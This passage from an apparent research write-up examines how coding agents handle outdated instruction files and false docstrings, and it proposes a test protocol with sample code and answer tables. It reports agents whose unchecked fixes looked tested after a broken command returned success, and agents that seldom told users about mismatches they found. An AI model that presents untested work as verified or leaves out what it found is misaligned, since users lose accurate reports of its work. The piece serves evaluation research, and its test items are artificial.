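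The exact sizes are uncertain. Among ten runs of the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Even on six control tasks in code that was identical in both versions, input tokens differed by 3.8%.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents follow comments, because the deleted comments were mostly redundant and the experiment measured effort. Trivedi and Schmitt mention a comment that could matter much more, `# keep in sync with metrics/launch_rate.py`, which could lead an agent to open a second file. A tester could run the agent with and without that line and count how often it updates both files.

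### Outdated instruction files

More direct evidence exists on agents that receive wrong text, but it concerns instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, not docstrings. Developers use these files to give guidance on a whole project, and the agent's software loads them at the start of every session.

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects whose instruction files required conventions that the code didn't follow. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of scored choices. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents to prioritize the existing code, the agents followed the code in about nine of ten choices.

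Xu and Wu think the agents favoured the file because developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, which protects the models from commands hidden in web pages and files. If so, the 90.1% may not apply to docstrings, because they reach the agent as tool output, just as the code does.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, November 2026) tested three real outdated lines from active projects. In each case, developers had moved some files without updating the instructions. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs with the line left outdated, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

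| Outdated line | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an old path when the task led them to it. Every fix in the first project needed a test run. In the second, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. They never used the old path in the third project, but none of its tasks required the file that had moved, so this result doesn't show that agents distrust lines that give an outdated path.

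The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions, but Sonnet used more tool calls with the outdated test command (7.8 per task) than with the corrected one (5.8), though this comparison was exploratory. Removing the command did not reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

The outdated command could also make an unchecked fix look tested. The old folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and returned an error. But the agents had piped the output through `tail`, a program that shows only the last lines, and the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

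Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later found the current one, typically within two calls. Only 21 told the user about the mismatch in their final message. No agent suggested correcting the instruction, and none edited the file. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the users had asked only for a bug fix, but a one-sentence warning would have saved later sessions the same search.

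The agents mentioned the instruction file before using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs, so their messages rarely showed its influence. GPT-4o's reasoning likewise never mentioned the false comments that misled it. A false docstring could be harder to recover from than an outdated path, because a missing folder produces an error while a wrong boundary rule may not.

### A protocol for altered docstrings

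The following invented task tests whether an agent checks a docstring against existing code:

```python
# words.py
from rules import is_long

def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
    """Count the words that have at least limit characters."""
    return sum(is_long(w, limit) for w in text.split())
```

In `rules.py`, `is_long` returns `len(word) > limit`, so the docstring is false. The agent has to add a function, `highest_limit(word)`, that returns the highest limit at which `count_long_words` still counts the word. For "small", the correct answer is 4, but an agent that trusts the docstring will return 5. The agent can find the error by opening `rules.py` or by running the function.

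Putting the comparison in another file reproduces a mistake found in real code. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java docstring that wrongly claimed a text search ignored capitalization, and the comparison itself happened several calls deeper. The paper's collection contains 71 mismatches that developers later corrected. A tester could restore these false docstrings instead of inventing new ones.

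The tester needs six versions of each task. These are the correct answers for "small":

| Docstring | Code uses `>` | Code uses `>=` |
|---|---|---|
| "more than" | 4 (docstring true) | 5 (docstring false) |
| "at least" | 4 (docstring false) | 5 (docstring true) |
| None | 4 | 5 |

Using both rules in the code prevents a habit of assuming "more than" from looking like careful checking.

A separate task tests whether the agent follows a requirement. The tester removes the body of `is_long`, asks the agent to write it, and puts the rule in the docstring of an interface in another file, so the correct program depends on that docstring. The tester runs the task with each of the two rules in the docstring, with no rule, and with each rule in the user's request instead. If the agent follows "at least" in the request but not in the docstring, it is able to write the program, and the tester can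 check the log to see whether it ever saw the docstring.

| What to record | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent saw the text | Search the tool output before the relevant edit for the docstring's sentence, because an agent may open only part of a file |
| Whether the text shaped the edit | Run hidden tests for both rules and compare versions |
| Whether the agent checked it | Log whether it opened the code underneath or ran a boundary case |
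| Whether it noticed a conflict | Count mentions in its messages and in its final report separately |
| Whether it repaired anything | Compare the docstring and the old code before and after |
| Effort | Count tool calls, tokens and returns to edited files |

The main comparison should include every run, even those in which the agent never saw the docstring. An agent that opens more files may be more careful, or it may be struggling, so the runs in which the agent saw the docstring are not a random sample. Results for those runs alone can help explain a difference but can't establish its cause.

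Before the test, the tester has to search the project for other statements of the rule. Tests, callers, manuals and installed copies of the package can contain it, and an agent can recover the old docstring from the version history. The edited project also has to work. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept a rewritten project only if tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the unsolved issue still failed.

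The same study shows why unfamiliar projects are better. Renaming and rewriting well-known projects lowered agents' success by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but the same changes didn't lower it on issues that appeared after the models' release. Private or very recent code reduces the chance that an agent remembers the function.

The request to the agent should not mention possible errors. *DocPrism* (2025) reports that models with standard prompts flagged 90–97% of functions when asked to find mismatches between code and documentation. The versions with true docstrings will show how often agents raise false alarms when they aren't asked to look for errors. All versions should use the same request, tools and instruction file.

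Thirty tasks of the first type, with six versions and five runs each, would take 900 runs. At about 300,000 tokens per run, roughly what Mehtiyev and colleagues measured in the test-command case, those runs would use 270 million tokens. The test still needs the usual controls for sampling noise, but adding tasks may help more than adding runs. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested harmless code changes on 54 issues and found the effects concentrated in a few of them, so the tester should publish results for each task as well as the average.

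If agents often return 5 when the code requires 4, the tester can add the sentence "If the documentation and the code disagree, follow the code," as with misleading function names. If they still return 5, the tester can check the log to see whether they opened `rules.py` or ran the function.
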